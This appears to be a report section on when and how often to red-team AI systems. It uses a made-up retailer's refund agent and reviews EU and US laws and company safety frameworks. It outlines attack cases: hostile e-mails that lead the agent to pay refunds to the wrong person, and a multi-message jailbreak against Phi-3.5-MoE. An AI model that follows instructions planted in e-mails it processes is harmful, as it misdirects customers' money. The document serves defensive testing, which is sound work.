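Testing can reasonably stop when testers who are free to invent new attacks take much longer to find each new flaw than they did before. A high score on the old attacks is a poor reason to stop, because the engineers may have trained the model on them.

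### Why some attacks must be held back

Microsoft's figure of 75% may partly reflect models learning to recognise the red team's prompts or similar ones. The engineers built some of the training data to address specific risks that the red team had reported, then measured the improvement on prompts that the red team had used. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages that the red team tried, but an attack spread over several messages produced harmful content in all four. This would be expected if the model had mostly learned about familiar attacks, although the test doesn't establish the cause.

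Suppose the retailer's red team has 120 hostile e-mails that fooled the first release candidate. They fall into 12 groups of ten, and each group exploits a different weakness. The red team gives the engineers eight groups to train on and keeps the other four to itself.

| E-mails | Worked before the repair | Work after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups used in training | 80 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
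| Four groups held back | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The repair appeared to stop 95% of attacks when retested with the training e-mails, but only 55% with the held-back e-mails. The lower figure is a better guide to how the agent will handle a fraudster who tries something new.

The red team has to hold back whole groups of similar e-mails. If it had set aside 40 e-mails at random, nearly every one would have closely resembled some of the training examples, and the result would have been much closer to 95%.

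Held-back attacks also become less reliable as a test the more they are used. If the engineers try ten repairs and keep the one that does best on the held-back e-mails, they have fitted the agent to those e-mails without training on them. The red team should therefore use the set sparingly and report only a total. Before release, the retailer has to give the 18 working attacks to the engineers to fix, even though they can then no longer provide a clean measurement and the red team has to write new ones. On a live service, the engineers should start fixing a dangerous flaw as soon as it is found.

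New attacks make it harder to compare versions, as happened when Cunningham and colleagues changed half of their questions between tests. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed set of attacks to compare versions and a fresh set to estimate how well the system handles unfamiliar ones.

### How long a new flaw stays undiscovered

After release, a developer can estimate how long a new flaw will typically go unnoticed. Suppose it tests every T days, and each test has a probability d of finding the flaw. If the flaw appears at a random moment, the next test comes T/2 days later on average.

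That test may miss it. If every test has the same independent chance of success, finding the flaw takes 1/d tests on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each of the remaining 1/d − 1 tests adds another T days, so the mean time until discovery is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

A weaker test can find flaws sooner than a stronger one if it runs often enough. If the retailer's experts test every 90 days and find 90% of the flaws present each time, a new flaw goes undetected for an average of 90 × (1/0.9 − 1/2), or 55 days. With a weekly automated test that finds only 20%, the average is 7 × (1/0.2 − 1/2), or about 32 days.

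Testing a change before it goes live works better than either. If experts catch 90% of the new version's flaws before release, those flaws never reach customers. The other 10% last 55 days on average before a quarterly test finds them, so the average across all flaws in the change is 5.5 days. But this applies only to changes the retailer knows about.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company finished one set three days late because its teams were improving their methods, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

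By the formula, tests must improve a lot to make up for doubling the interval between them. If a quarterly test finds half of new flaws, the mean delay is 135 days, and a six-monthly test has to find 80% to match that. If the quarterly test finds 90%, no six-monthly test can match it, because even a perfect one would leave flaws in place for 90 days on average. It may be too harsh to apply the formula to Anthropic, though, because the company was measuring dangerous abilities, which change mainly when it trains a new model, while flaws in a live service can appear on any day.

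### Choosing an interval

More frequent tests cost more, and the retailer can weigh that cost against the losses they prevent. Let K be the cost of one test, r the number of new flaws a year and h the loss for each day that a flaw goes undiscovered. If the retailer repairs every flaw as soon as it finds it, the yearly cost of testing and losses is:

365K/T + r·h·T(1/d − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

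T = √(365K / (r·h·(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose an expert test costs €15,000 and finds 90% of flaws, two new flaws appear each year, and each flaw costs €200 a day. The best interval is about 150 days, at a total cost of about €73,000 a year. Testing every 90 days would cost about €83,000, so a moderate error in the interval adds little to the total. If each flaw costs €550 a day, the best interval falls to 90 days. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the daily loss per flaw, so that loss has to quadruple before the retailer should test twice as often.

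The retailer will have to guess r and h at first, but for ordinary financial losses it can replace the guesses with estimates from its records after a year. The calculation is most useful for these losses, because the retailer can't sensibly put a daily price on a flaw that could injure someone.

### Flaws that the automated suite never sees

The formula for the mean delay assumes that a test which misses a flaw this week has a fresh chance of finding it next week. Testing by an expert who tries different attacks each time may come close to meeting this assumption. An automated suite often doesn't meet it, because it runs much the same attacks every week. If all of them are in English, then however many times the suite runs, it will miss a flaw that appears only in Polish e-mails.

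A weekly test suite with a 20% detection rate may have a 20% chance of finding any given flaw on each run, in which case the mean delay before detection is 32 days. Or it may always find the same fifth of flaws and never the rest. It then finds that fifth after an average of 3.5 days, but the other four-fifths last until someone else finds them.

The next table assumes the second case and adds expert tests that can find 90% of flaws of any kind.

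| Schedule | Mean time until discovery |
|---|---|
| Weekly suite alone | No limit, because it never finds 80% of flaws |
| Quarterly expert tests alone | 55 days |
| Weekly suite and quarterly expert tests | 45 days |
| Daily suite and quarterly expert tests | 44 days |
| Weekly suite and expert tests every 45 days | 23 days |
| Weekly suite that can see 40% of flaws, and quarterly expert tests | 34 days |

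Running the suite daily instead of weekly makes almost no difference here, because it only speeds up the discovery of flaws that the suite already finds quickly. Doubling the number of expert tests halves the delay but also doubles the largest cost. Expanding the range of flaws the suite can detect may be the best value, and expert findings are a natural source of new tests.

The retailer can use the experts' reports to estimate how much its suite misses. If experts find ten flaws that were present for at least a month and the suite had reported two of them, the suite probably catches about a fifth of the flaws experts can find. The estimate leaves out flaws that both miss, which is one reason to keep a bug bounty and read customers' complaints.

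### Turning a finding into a regression test

Most regression tests begin as a problem that a person found. Suppose an expert gets the refund agent to send money to someone other than the buyer. The report needs to record the exact model, system prompt, tools and settings, or nobody will be able to repeat the attack. OWASP, an organisation known for its software security guidance, also states reproducible findings as an aim of its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), whose method ends with repair.

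The team then defines failure by its outcome, such as "a payment goes to anyone except the buyer." That definition will still be right after the retailer replaces the model. "The agent replies with the words 'refund approved'" is a poor definition because the next model may phrase its replies differently.

The test should fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. If it passes on both, it doesn't test the repair. As in the persistence test, one attempt on each version isn't enough. If the attack still works 20% of the time, 14 attempts reduce the chance of missing it to about 4%, and rarer flaws need more attempts.

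The team should also add versions with different wording, languages and order details, and withhold some of them from the engineers. It should include similar but honest e-mails too, such as one from a customer who really has changed bank accounts, to check that the repair hasn't made the agent ignore them.

The last of the Japan AI Safety Institute's 15 red-teaming steps is a follow-up, in which the team checks whether the planned improvements have been made and repeats the red teaming if necessary. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic described using findings from red teams and bug bounties to update its classifiers regularly. After a finding has been used in training, testers can still use it to check whether an old flaw has returned, but no longer to measure how the system handles new attacks.

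### Which events should trigger a retest?

The Japan AI Safety Institute says red teaming "is not a process that is conducted once and considered complete". It recommends periodic tests and lists several changes that call for a new one. The first is drift, which can be data drift, where the inputs change, or concept drift, where the right response to the same input changes.

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | What to retest |
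|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The retailer opens in Poland, and Polish e-mails arrive | The existing attacks in Polish, plus new ones by Polish speakers |
| Concept drift | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | Requests between the old limit and the new one |
| Added or changed safeguards | Engineers replace the filter on incoming e-mails | Attacks on the whole system, and honest e-mails that the filter might block |
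| Further training | The retailer fine-tunes the model on recent replies | The full regression suite, held-back attacks and new expert attacks |
| New system prompt | Managers want a friendlier tone | The regression suite and a short expert test |

A new safeguard belongs on the list because it can bring new bugs with it, as Anthropic's prototype classifiers did.

The institute also calls for a test when new threats or unexpected problems appear, for example in systems that keep learning from their users. After release, the team can either test each part of the system separately and then the whole, or concentrate on a particular threat. The second approach suits most events that trigger a test, since the retailer doesn't need to examine its training data again just because it has a new filter.

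A worrying result can also trigger more testing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the level of cybersecurity ability that the company calls Critical. It ran further evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level, which required stronger safeguards for its release.

Developers have to choose triggers for retesting that fit the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, covers new frontier models and major changes in how people can use an existing one, such as permission to fine-tune it. But if a model lacks dangerous abilities, a version that OpenAI fine-tunes from it ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in ability. That makes sense for weapons and large cyberattacks, but it would be a bad rule for the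 refund agent, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable.

### What the law requires, and when

Duties to red team, to report and to be audited are different. A red team attacks the system, a report describes its risks to others, and an audit checks whether the developer has followed the rules. A developer can therefore pass an audit without anyone having found a new flaw.

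Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing (red teaming), but it sets no interval between tests. Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company applies the code. If OpenAI has reason to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident, it assesses the risks and updates its report on the model as appropriate. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under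 the code. The first exception looks too generous for safeguards, since attackers can get better at bypassing them even if the model hasn't changed.

US state laws focus on published plans and reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly independent third-party audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the notable difference from the other two states.

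| Law | Testing | Reports | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, at no fixed interval | Model report, with a decision every six months on updating it for the most capable models | No yearly audit |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework | Transparency and incident reports | None |
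| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework | Transparency and incident reports | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework, from 2028 | Transparency report before a new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is at imminent risk | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

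The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting incidents in Illinois. Developers there must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must start making disclosures to the state and protecting whistleblowers in January 2027, and their duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

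Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audit could also make a developer's promises about red teaming more binding. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists third-party evaluations among the subjects a framework must address. If a framework commits the developer to expert attacks every quarter, an auditor can ask for four reports, but a commitment only to test "as appropriate" leaves the auditor much less to check.

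### What AI companies have promised

Like the laws, the company frameworks set dates for reports more often than for red teaming. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect in its current form since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

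Two events require an analysis outside this cycle. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any covered by Anthropic's published risk analyses. The other is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but doesn't judge the results.

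The policy lists red teaming and bug bounties as ways to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks but sets no interval for either. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last rewritten in April 2025, relies mainly on triggers to decide when to test. Every model it covers must go through automated evaluations before release. Expert red teaming is one of several "deep dives" that an internal safety group can request if it wants more evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that automated evaluations let the company test more often now that it updates its models more frequently.

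This saves experts' time for difficult cases, but the evaluations, like any automated suite, may be unable to detect some abilities. Their scores would then give the group no reason to call in the experts who might find them. The group can still ask for those experts, and the framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

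In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has since revised the framework.

### A schedule for the refund agent

The retailer doesn't develop frontier models, so it can choose its own timetable instead of following the duties in these laws and frameworks. The invented timetable below combines all three types of schedule.

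| Date | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Engineers finish the written design | Two-day review of tools, data and permissions |
| 15 February | Proof of concept with dummy payments | A week of expert attacks, with a comparison of models, prompts and data |
| 15 March to 23 April | First snapshots of the retailer's own model | Three two-week rounds of attack and repair, with a third of the attacks held back |
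| 26 April | Release candidate | Two weeks of attacks by new testers, who also use the held-back set |
| 24 May | Real payments, for staff only | Checks of permissions, the refund limit and the off switch before the connection opens |
| 7 June | Launch to 2% of customers | Weekly automated suite begins; on Saturday 12 June, a few false refunds to test accounts, to time the staff's response |
| 5 July | Launch to all customers | Automated suite on the final settings beforehand; bug bounty opens |
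| 6 September | Nothing planned | First quarterly expert test |
| 4 October | Shorter return period and a new system prompt | Regression suite and a day of expert attacks before the prompt goes live |
| 8 November | Christmas rush approaches | Quarterly expert test, four weeks early |
| 17 January 2028 | Fine-tuning on replies from 2027 | Full regression suite, new held-back attacks and a week of expert attacks before the new model replaces the old one |

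The expert test in January is thorough enough to count as the quarterly one, so the next can wait until April. A one-day test like the one in October shouldn't delay the next quarterly test, because it covers only the new prompt and the shorter return period.

The retailer should run extra tests when something unexpected happens. If a customer reports a false refund in August, the red team should look for related flaws that week instead of waiting for September. After each quarterly test, the team can use its logs to check how long each flaw had been present and whether the weekly suite should have caught it. If the experts keep finding costly flaws that are months old, the retailer should bring the next test forward. If a year of tests finds only flaws that cost little, it can move towards the 150-day interval and spend the savings on a wider automated suite.
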